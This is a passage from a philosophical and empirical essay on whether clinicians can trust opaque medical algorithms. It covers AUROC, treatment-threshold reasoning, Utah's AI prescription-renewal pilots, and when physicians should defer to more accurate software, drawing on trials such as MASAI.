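An algorithm can be widely used without having a good record. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals were using it before outside researchers had tested it adequately. In the 2021 outside evaluation already mentioned, it missed most patients with sepsis and had an AUROC of only 0.63.

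AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A sepsis model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which an alarm goes off. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also raises more false alarms, and the curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at each threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The Epic Sepsis Model therefore put about 63 out of 100 such pairs in the right order. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

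Durán mistakes AUROC for the percentage of correct answers when he takes an AUROC of 0.954 to mean that a program classified about 95% of its cases correctly. The percentage correct also depends on the threshold and on how common the disease is. NICE puts confirmed cancers at 6% of urgent skin referrals, so a program that labelled every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time, but it would miss every cancer and have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC isn't enough for a hospital either, because it doesn't measure how many patients the software will miss at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

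The market has grown quickly since then. Sagona and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 medical AI devices by September 2024, but this total doesn't show how well each company had tested its product. The skin-cancer software DERM has much more evidence behind it than the sepsis model had when hospitals adopted it. That evidence is still limited for people with black or brown skin, so the same DERM result can deserve more confidence for one patient than for another.

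Sagona and colleagues compare medical AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors trust although its precise mechanism is unclear. That trust has grown through decades of use, and clinical trials and regulation have reinforced it. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* seem to want similar grounds for trusting AI. They asked for clinical evaluation and performance studies before it enters routine practice, and worried about whether the training data were representative.

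### Objections to relying on reliability

Véliz and colleagues object that Durán and Jongsma contradict themselves by saying that computational reliabilism does not require transparency while also calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma call computational reliabilism a genuine alternative to transparency, which suggests that transparency is not necessary, but they do not withdraw the earlier statement. Perhaps they mean that transparency is one more useful but dispensable indicator of reliability. That would be a sensible position, but it requires an opaque explainer to provide some evidence about the algorithm, which the regress argument seemed to rule out.

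Véliz and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can become less reliable over time. They imagine one that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear and the patient's postcode is near a toxic factory, the algorithm uses the postcode to correctly diagnose a severe form. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has disappeared, but the algorithm still treats the postcode as a warning and overestimates how severe the disease is. Freezing the software's code would not prevent this error, because the code never changed.

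Durán's 2025 chapter partly answers this example, which his earlier reply with Jongsma does not address. He treats judgements of reliability as provisional, includes maintenance among the things that make an algorithm reliable, and says that an algorithm becomes unreliable if its failures persist. Monitoring would probably reveal the problem eventually, but only after some patients had been misdiagnosed. If the model were a readable equation, anyone could see that it used the postcode, and someone who knew about the factory could correct the model on the day the factory closed. This is an advantage of transparency, because past accuracy cannot show which facts about the world it depends on.

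In their other example, an algorithm detects a tumour, a surgeon removes it, and the laboratory confirms that it was cancer. In validation, this counts as a success. But some tumours would never have harmed the patient, and nobody can tell from his recovery whether his was one of them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised controlled trials can reveal such overtreatment. If patients randomly assigned to care with the algorithm had more operations but no fewer deaths than those assigned to care without it, this would suggest that many of the operations were unnecessary. Population statistics might show the same pattern, though less conclusively, so trials are probably not the only way to detect overtreatment. Durán and Jongsma do not answer this point either. They could add trials to their open-ended list of indicators, but a trial measures whether using the algorithm helps patients,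 and an algorithm can fail to do so even if its labels are true.

Thomas Grote, another commentator, suggested considering an algorithm's uncertainty about its results. Durán and Jongsma accept uncertainty quantification as a possible indicator, to be combined with others. Overall success rates do not distinguish a typical mole from a strange one, and uncertainty estimates for individual predictions could help with this. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) explain in *Second opinion needed* that such estimates would also let a model abstain when its uncertainty is high. One radiologist in the prostate study complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". However, the estimates also need validation. When a classifier reports 90% confidence, about nine in ten of those labels should be right.

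Outsiders can use these indicators only if developers disclose the evidence. Under a proposal called design publicity, developers would publish an algorithm's goals and values, how they turned these into a design, how well the algorithm performs, and what changes when they retrain it. For a skin classifier, this would include the range of skin types and lighting in the training images. A physician could learn this without understanding the algorithm's internal workings, but she would still depend on someone to check that the disclosures were accurate.

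### Durán's later version

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán sorts the indicators into three groups. The first covers technical performance, such as error rates and how the developers handled their data. The second covers how well the algorithm fits established scientific knowledge, including expert knowledge. The third covers social processes, such as debate and replication, through which communities accept or reject an algorithm.

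Durán shows why technical performance is not enough with the program that had an AUROC of 0.954, which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. He holds that however accurate the program was, Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that somebody was a criminal from his face. This seems to conflict with his definition, on which a belief is justified if the algorithm's outputs are true most of the time, but the accuracy figure only shows that the program matched the labels in one collection of photographs. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the program took no account of either. In medicine, the Optum software described earlier had a similar fault, because even accurate predictions of what patients would cost would not make it reliable about how ill they were.

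The social indicators are harder to defend as they stand, because a community might accept an algorithm after good marketing. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make them more specific by including staff training, incident reports, audits, and telling users when an update changes the software. Unlike popularity, these practices are relevant to reliability because they can expose errors.

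Durán says that no indicator is decisive and that each one's weight varies with the context, but he leaves open how to rank indicators that conflict. A hospital could use his three groups of indicators to find gaps in the evidence for a product, but not to decide when the evidence was sufficient. If a classifier did well in validation but local dermatologists kept rejecting its labels, the hospital could not use the theory to decide which fact should count for more.

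### Judging the clinician and the algorithm together

A patient usually hears a diagnosis that his physician reached with the algorithm's help, so the reliability of the algorithm alone does not settle whether he should believe it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore apply computational reliabilism to the clinician and the algorithm as a team. On their account, a patient is justified in believing the team's diagnosis if the way they work together is reliable. As one indicator of this they propose complementarity, which means that the team makes fewer errors than either would alone. If L stands for the error on a set of cases, a team achieves complementarity when:

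L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Suppose a dermatologist misclassifies 12 of 100 lesions and an algorithm misclassifies 10. If they misclassify 7 when working together, they achieve complementarity, meaning the team is more accurate than either alone. If they misclassify 11, the algorithm has helped the dermatologist, but the team is less accurate than the algorithm alone.

Ferrario and colleagues do not think complementarity is necessary for reliability, because nobody can improve on a perfect algorithm. It is also not sufficient, because a team that got 50 lesions wrong would achieve it if its members got 55 and 60 wrong separately. A good overall result can hide failures in a particular group of patients. Researchers can measure complementarity only once they know the correct diagnoses, so it gives the patient evidence about how such teams have done before but does not show whether his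 diagnosis is correct.

In practice, it is hard for a human and an AI working together to outperform the better of the two. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. Human-AI teams often did better than humans alone, but on prediction tasks, which Ferrario and colleagues take to include diagnosis, they did worse on average than the better of the two members. The meta-analysis covers many fields, so it cannot show how a particular dermatology clinic will perform. But given these results, a hospital should not assume that adding a clinician to an accurate algorithm will reduce errors.

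### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The team can do better only if the clinician notices when the algorithm is wrong. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might protect clinicians against automation bias by giving them some familiarity with how an algorithm works. Explanations could be useful in this way even if the regress argument succeeded. A physician who saw a heatmap highlight a ruler beside the mole would have good reason to doubt the label, even if she couldn't follow the program that drew the heatmap.

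The evidence so far is discouraging. In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the algorithm's confidence reliably produced complementarity. In the randomised study described earlier, image-based explanations also did not help clinicians discount a biased model. Mattioli and Pelillo criticise researchers who evaluate explanations by how plausible users find them, since a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. A better test would give clinicians a mixture of correct and incorrect labels, with and without the explanation, and count how many errors they caught and how many correct labels they wrongly rejected.

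## Why a reliable output is seldom sufficient reason to treat

A clinician who caught all of an algorithm's errors would still have to decide how to act on its correct outputs. Durán and Jongsma illustrate the problem with an algorithm that predicts whether a preterm baby will develop late-onset sepsis, an infection that can be fatal. When the algorithm detects a raised risk, some physicians give antibiotics as soon as possible to prevent the infection. Others wait for the first symptoms, because they think the side effects of antibiotics are acceptable only once the infection is certain. Both groups accept the prediction and would say they are putting safety first. Treating early exposes some babies to side effects unnecessarily, while waiting allows some infections that antibiotics could have prevented.

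### From a prediction to a decision

Some invented numbers show how these physicians can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose that 2% of preterm babies develop late-onset sepsis. The algorithm has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the babies who will develop it, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the other babies unflagged. Out of 10,000 babies, 200 will develop sepsis, and the algorithm flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 who will not. The chance that a flagged baby will develop sepsis is therefore:

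180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 15.5%

A physician who concluded from the alert that the baby would get sepsis would be wrong about five times out of six. But the baby's risk is almost eight times higher than before the alert, which may be reason enough to treat.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised a rule for such decisions, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out in *The threshold model revisited*. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with not treating him, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as:

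p > H / (H + B)

If antibiotics help a baby who needs them nine times as much as they harm one who doesn't, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The flagged baby's risk of 15.5% is above this, so a physician who accepts that ratio should treat. If the benefit is only three times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and the physician should wait.

The physicians may use different ratios because they disagree about facts. Here B is the benefit of treating now instead of waiting until the first symptoms appear, so a physician who thinks antibiotics usually work well at that point will put B lower. Research could settle this part of the disagreement.

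But the physicians might disagree even if they shared every fact. Suppose both accept that early antibiotics prevent 60% of infections and cause side effects in 30% of all treated babies. One physician thinks that five cases of side effects are as bad as one infection. For every 100 treated babies who would otherwise have developed sepsis, she counts 60 infections prevented, minus side effects as bad as 6 infections, for a net benefit of 54. For every 100 who would have stayed healthy, she counts only the harm of 6, so her ratio of benefit to harm is nine to one. Her colleague thinks that two cases of side effects are as bad as one infection. He therefore counts the side effects as 15 infections, and his ratio is 45 to 15, or three to one. As a result, she treats while he waits, although they agree on every fact that an algorithm or a clinical trial could provide. Djulbegovic and colleagues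 criticise the original rule for leaving such values implicit, and they add a term for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment.

The physicians' third option is to find out more. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, calculate one threshold below which a physician should withhold treatment and a higher one above which she should treat without further tests. Between the two, she should test and act on the result. A test that raised the baby's risk to 40%, or lowered it to 3%, would bring both physicians to the same decision without changing what either values.

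### Values hidden in the output

Replacing the black box with a readable equation would not settle the disagreement. The equation might let a physician notice that the alert depended on a faulty heart-rate reading and lower her estimate of the risk, but this would change p, not H or B. If the equation worked properly and also gave 15.5%, she and her colleague would still disagree.

However, opacity can make value judgements in the output harder to find. The simplest example is the cut-off for an alert. A developer who programs the algorithm to flag every baby with a risk above 10% has in effect decided that B is nine times H, and a physician who sees only a warning light cannot know this. The developer could fix the problem by displaying the risk as a percentage or publishing the cut-off, without explaining how the algorithm works. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives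 it the more serious label. This also favours false alarms over missed cancers, but anyone can read about it in the NICE guidance.

Value judgements in treatment recommendations are harder to detect. Véliz and colleagues imagine a patient and a clinician whose black-box algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy. They think informed consent may be undermined because the patient and clinician have little way of knowing whether the recommendation reflects judgements about pain tolerance, longevity, bodily integrity or resuscitation. The developers may not know either. If the algorithm learned from the decisions of oncologists who usually chose the treatment with the longest survival, it may have picked up their preference without anyone intending it.

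Researchers could look for such preferences from the outside. They could enter the same patient twice, once as somebody who wants to live as long as possible and once as somebody who wants to stay out of hospital, and see whether the recommendation changes. But they can only test for values they have thought of, whereas a readable model might reveal one they hadn't considered.

### Giving patients a choice

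Durán and Jongsma consider the worry that algorithms will rank treatments by how long they extend patients' lives. A patient who would rather minimise suffering might then be unable to choose that, and medicine would return to paternalism, with somebody else deciding what is good for him. They reply that this problem comes from a lack of choice, not opacity. This is fair, because a fully transparent program that offered only one treatment would have the same fault.

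The proposed remedy is for the system to rank several suitable treatments. The physician or the system would add information about risks and side effects, and the physician would discuss with the patient which treatment, if any, suits him. She would need to be able to explain what each treatment would mean for him, but not how the algorithm produced the ranking.

A longer list of treatments still involves a value judgement, because the treatments have to be ordered by some criterion. Suppose one course of chemotherapy gives patients an average of 14 months to live, with frequent hospital stays, and a milder one gives them 12 months, mostly at home. A ranking by survival puts the harsher course first, and a patient may take that as medical advice. It would be better to show survival, side effects and time in hospital separately for each treatment, and let the patient decide which matters most.

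Even then, the quality of his choice depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the patients in the training data who had the milder treatment were frailer to begin with, the algorithm may underestimate how long he would live on that treatment. He would then be choosing freely, but with the wrong information. Durán and Jongsma's reply does not cover this case, and a readable model might help here.

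One objection is that conversational systems can now ask a patient how he feels about pain and hospital stays, and could use his answers to work out a treatment threshold for him personally. They might have more time for this than a busy oncologist, who may guess at his values and get them wrong. Durán and Jongsma anticipated software that takes account of preferences, and wrote that there could still be good reasons not to follow it blindly. But they hardly say what those reasons are, beyond a footnote about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to studies they cite, COMPAS has had a bad influence on judges.

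Some better reasons for caution are that patients often work out what they want during a discussion, and that the wording of a question can steer the answer. But both problems also arise when a doctor asks the questions, so the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that only a physician can bring a patient's values into a decision. The software's recommendation is still not sufficient by itself, because the patient has to agree to the treatment. He can also tell the software only what he knows, and some relevant facts will be in blood results he has never seen.

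### Screening without a doctor

Ganapini claims that an opaque output is "rarely" a sufficient reason for a clinical decision. Under the threshold rule, it can be sufficient when the probability falls on the same side of every threshold that a reasonable person might use. In the sepsis example, an alert is not sufficient because the resulting 15.5% risk lies between two reasonable physicians' thresholds. But if the algorithm does not flag a baby, the risk falls to 20 in 8,840, or about 0.2%, which is far below both thresholds, so both physicians would withhold antibiotics and keep watching for symptoms.

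Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, often meets this condition. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which Hanhart and Zohar describe as the first autonomous diagnostic system in any specialty to read photographs of the retina without a physician's review at the point of care. It determines whether a patient in primary care should see an eye specialist. In prospective studies of real-world screening, current deep-learning systems for this disease, not just IDx-DR, have a pooled AUROC of 0.959 for disease that warrants referral and 0.974 for disease that threatens sight.

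Hanhart and Zohar treat autonomous retinal screening as an extreme case, because the clinician has a verdict and an image but no way to check one against the other. Yet acting on this verdict is easier to justify than giving antibiotics to a flagged baby. A needless referral causes the patient some inconvenience and worry, while a needed one may save their sight, so B is many times larger than H and the threshold is low. The specialist also examines the eye before treating it. Patients whom the software wrongly clears don't get this examination, so their safety depends on being screened again before the damage becomes serious.

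### Renewing and writing prescriptions

Prescribing is a harder case because the software's output can lead directly to treatment. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene.

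The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of 192 drugs. The software may not start a treatment, change one or renew controlled substances. A patient proves his identity, photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in his health. The software compares his answers with dispensing records and refers doubtful cases to a physician, and he or his pharmacist can also ask for one. Physicians' oversight decreases in three phases:

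- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, a physician still had to approve every renewal in the pilot before it reached the pharmacy, so the software was not yet acting alone.

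Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. Agreement rises to 97% if it includes cases in which the first physician wanted more information but a second approved the renewal. That count is generous, because it gives a recommendation a second chance at approval. When the software declined to renew, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, officials report that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

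All these figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, and they measure agreement, not patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the state office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that the software would be safe alone, because a physician was approving every renewal. Even if 250 patients in a row suffered no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

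The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the software was in use, wrote in April that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. This is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it cannot justify the later phases, which lack that safeguard.

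The office makes a better case in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which points out that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with only a limited look at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. Refusing a renewal is not always safe either, because patients can come to harm when they run out of medicine.

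But the office also concedes that complete records matter most in long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers. A patient may feel well while his kidneys are getting worse, and so be unable to report the decline. According to the memorandum, the list of drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes blood tests for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone or certain drugs that prevent blood clots, and it proposes removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. These proposals suggest that the software had inadequate information for some drugs on the original list.

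Utah agreed not to discipline Doctronic, or physicians who merely lend their names to its renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Harmed patients keep their legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the officials' slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability.

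A newer pilot in Utah makes a stronger case for letting software act alone. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that scores acne from images of the patient's face and can prescribe any of eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the app can move to a phase with less oversight only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a patient who needs immediate referral to a physician. Doctronic's initial agreement rate of 91% would not meet this standard.

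John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says AI should not practise medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards that apply to humans. This concern is reasonable for medicine in general but less convincing for acne creams, some of which people can already buy without seeing a doctor.

Letting software act alone is easiest to defend when the task is narrow, its errors are reversible, and a person checks the result before an error can do lasting damage. A narrow task is easier to test and leaves less room for reasonable people to disagree about what to do. Whether an error is reversible depends on the drug, since a patient can stop using a cream that irritates his skin but may not recover from a major bleed. If physicians review only 5% to 10% of prescription renewals, they may discover that the software handles a certain drug badly, but at least 90% of renewals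 go unchecked. That may be enough for an acne cream, but a physician should review every renewal of a drug that prevents blood clots, early enough to stop the patient from taking the wrong tablets.

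## Whether clinicians should defer when the algorithm is more accurate

A physician who reviews an algorithm's output protects patients only if she is usually right when she overrules it. Suppose the algorithm that labelled the man's mole "melanoma" misclassifies fewer lesions than his physician does. If she overrules it because the mole looks harmless to her, she is probably making a mistake, and may leave a cancer untreated. A rule that keeps clinicians in charge would then harm some of the patients it is meant to protect. This is the most serious objection to Ganapini's advice to trust clinicians and not algorithms, because a doctor who is committed to her patients can still be wrong.

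### The case for deferring

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect AI systems to surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. They argue that practitioners will then have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the AI's. They see this as a problem because the systems will often be black boxes, so a physician who fulfils the obligation will adopt verdicts she cannot explain to her patients, which conflicts with the ideal of patient-centred medicine. The conflict is milder if the verdict is only a diagnosis, because she can accept it and still work out with her patient what to do about it.

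The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stricter kind of deference to authorities in general. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces her view to Joseph Raz's "pre-emption thesis", on which an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the same view about software "AI preemptionism". A physician who followed it, and who recognised the algorithm as an authority on moles, would let the label "melanoma" replace the evidence of the mole's even colour and regular border instead of weighing one against the other.

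The main support for deferring is the track-record argument. If a source is right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its answer every time. If you give some weight to your own opinion, you will sometimes depart from the better source, and unless you can tell when it is wrong, you will lose more correct answers than you gain.

### When overriding helps

An invented example shows how strong this argument is and where it stops. A clinician and an algorithm separately answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is cancer, in 1,000 cases:

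| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | 740 | 160 |
| **Algorithm wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Working alone, the algorithm is right in 900 cases and the clinician in 800. They disagree in 220 cases, and she is right in only 60 of these, or 27%. If she overrode the algorithm in every disagreement, the final answers would all be her own, and 800 would be correct. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would override the algorithm in about 110 cases and be right in about 30 of them, and about 850 final answers would be correct. If she overrode it in exactly the 60 cases where she was right, 960 would be correct, which is the most that choosing between their answers could achieve because both are wrong in the remaining 40 cases.

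Let r be the number of overrides in which she is right and w the number in which she is wrong. Then:

final score = 900 + r − w

Overriding the algorithm helps only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. Being right in 80% of all cases does not show that she meets this standard, because she is wrong in most of the cases where she disagrees with a more accurate algorithm.

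She could meet it if she had some sign of when the algorithm was likely to be wrong. Suppose the photograph is blurred in 30 of the 60 disagreements in which she is right, but in only 16 of the 160 in which the algorithm is right. If she overrides the algorithm only when they disagree about a blurred photograph, the final score is 900 + 30 − 16, or 914. Because the algorithm is right in 160 disagreements and she is right in only 60, a sign helps only if it is more than 2.7 times as common when she is right as when the algorithm is. Blur is five times as common here. A feeling that the label looks wrong would not be enough, since she presumably has that feeling in all 220 disagreements.

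Counting correct answers treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose the algorithm labels a mole benign and the physician thinks there is still a 20% chance of melanoma. She thinks the algorithm is probably right, but if missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she should order a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 10%. Four out of five such biopsies would be unnecessary, but together they would still do her patients more good than harm. Overriding a reassuring label is therefore easier to justify than overriding a warning, unless the developers already accounted for the greater harm of a missed diagnosis when they set the threshold for each label.

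Hanhart and Zohar warn that agreement between a clinician and a black box can make her more certain without giving her better grounds. In the example, the two agree in 780 cases and are right in 740 of them, or 95%, compared with 90% for the algorithm alone. Agreement is therefore some evidence that they are right, provided she made up her mind before she saw the label. If the label swayed her, she would also agree with many of the algorithm's mistakes, and the warning would apply. Disagreement lowers the chance that the algorithm is right from 90% to 73%, which may be a good reason to order a biopsy or ask a colleague instead of choosing one of the two answers.

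### Weighing the algorithm's answer

Lange rejects preemptionism because he thinks familiar objections to deferring to human authorities apply more strongly to AI. An authority may have missed something the person deferring knows, and an algorithm's impressive record may lead users to assume it has already taken their evidence into account. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority, and software gives fewer of the signs of failure, such as hesitation or incoherent reasoning, that might make them reconsider. Finally, a physician who discards her own reasons in favor of an unexplained label is left with no understanding of the case.

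His alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the algorithm's output counts as one reason, often a weighty one, alongside the user's own. In practice, he says, the user should defer unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the algorithm has been validated.
- There is evidence that the algorithm is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
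- The user has independent reasons that the algorithm plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, because under both views the physician should accept the label in an ordinary case. A preemptionist could also accept the first two exceptions. For example, an algorithm tested mostly on pale skin may not be an authority on moles in Black patients, in which case it would not pre-empt the physician's judgement. The third exception does not help the clinician in the example, because she is right in 800 cases and the algorithm is right in 900, so they are not comparably reliable. She would need a better-qualified colleague or a second algorithm.

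The real disagreement is about the fourth exception, and here Lange's view is more plausible. Suppose the patient tells his physician that he burned the mole last week, and the algorithm has only a photograph. It would be absurd for her to ignore this just because the algorithm has a better record on moles in general. But Lange words the exception too broadly. A physician almost always has information the algorithm lacks, such as her patient's job or how worried he seems, and if any such fact allowed her to withhold deference, she could do so in nearly every case. The exception should apply only when the fact also makes it likely enough that the algorithm is wrong, as the blurred photograph did.

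Lange concedes that few current systems meet his conditions for being an authority. He thinks narrow medical-imaging software comes closest when it has been through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results.

### Whether software can be an authority

Some philosophers would deny that anyone owes deference to an algorithm at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But they also argue that when a clinician successfully integrates an AI system into her work, the two form a "hybrid" agent that can be both an expert and an authority. They conclude that questions about trust and deference should be about this pair. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine,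 they grant AI on its own at most weak authority in certain contexts.

This may be right about expertise, but it does not answer the objection. The track-record argument depends only on the algorithm being right more often. A patient whose physician misses his melanoma is no better off because the physician understands skin cancer and the algorithm does not. Treating the physician and algorithm as a single expert also leaves open what the physician should do when the two disagree. If her overrides cause more errors than they correct, the pair is less accurate than the algorithm alone, and it is unclear why anyone should defer to the pair.

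In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau's criticism of the analogy between AI and human experts. They argue that the analogy is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI may be a new kind of case in which the categories overlap. This fits the example well, since the clinician could have reason to follow the algorithm whichever category it belongs to.

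Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, disagree. They argue that medicine's authority comes from its scientific method, which looks for causes, not just accurate correlations. As long as medicine has that aim, they say, AI should be one of the doctor's tools, subject to the authority of medical practice. Their argument is persuasive about treatment. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, software might learn that people who take it tend to die and wrongly recommend against it. The argument is less persuasive about diagnosis, because a correlation between an image and a biopsy result may be enough to classify a mole.

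### Clinicians with and without software

The ideal test of whether clinicians can choose their overrides well would compare the clinician, the software and both together. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues comes close to this design. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases either with their usual resources or with those resources plus the language model GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

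On these cases, the physicians would apparently have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers. But they worked from written cases, which already contained the findings that somebody thought worth recording, and had no patient to examine or question. They therefore had no chance to obtain information that GPT-4 lacked, and having such information is the best reason for overriding it. Goh and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 failed to help because physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

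Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but Hanhart and Zohar describe another, which Everett and colleagues published in 2026. In that trial, clinicians with a language model did better than clinicians with conventional resources, whether the model gave its assessment before or after theirs. It too used written cases, and Everett and colleagues regard the results as a basis for further hypotheses. Even so, it suggests that physicians can gain more from such software than they did in the GPT-4 trial.

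The evidence from real patients is strongest in breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

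Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The final MASAI analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse, but did not show that it was better. AI-supported readings caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard readings, and were equally good at clearing women who did not have cancer. Interval cancers are the closest measure to a patient outcome in any of these studies. None of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

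MASAI is good evidence that radiologists should use this software, but it doesn't show that they should be able to overrule it, because no women were assigned to the software alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, is more relevant to that question because it compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms, including AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists read them without seeing the AI's results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many. The radiologist seems to have added a little, but these figures don't include how many healthy women each method would have recalled for more tests.

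An algorithm that outperforms clinicians on one set of images may also not do so at the next clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. Over 39 months of follow-up, the software caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7%. The software raised only slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. A clinician who had deferred to it from the first day because of its earlier results would have relied on results that did not quite apply.

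In colonoscopy, software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. The researchers did not count later cancers or deaths.

Sánchez suggests that software has helped more in these trials than in the one with GPT-4 because an endoscopist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same work as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the Everett trial is some evidence against it, but it fits the example of the 1,000 cases. An easy check gives the clinician the sign she needs to tell the software's mistakes from her own.

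### When the advice is wrong

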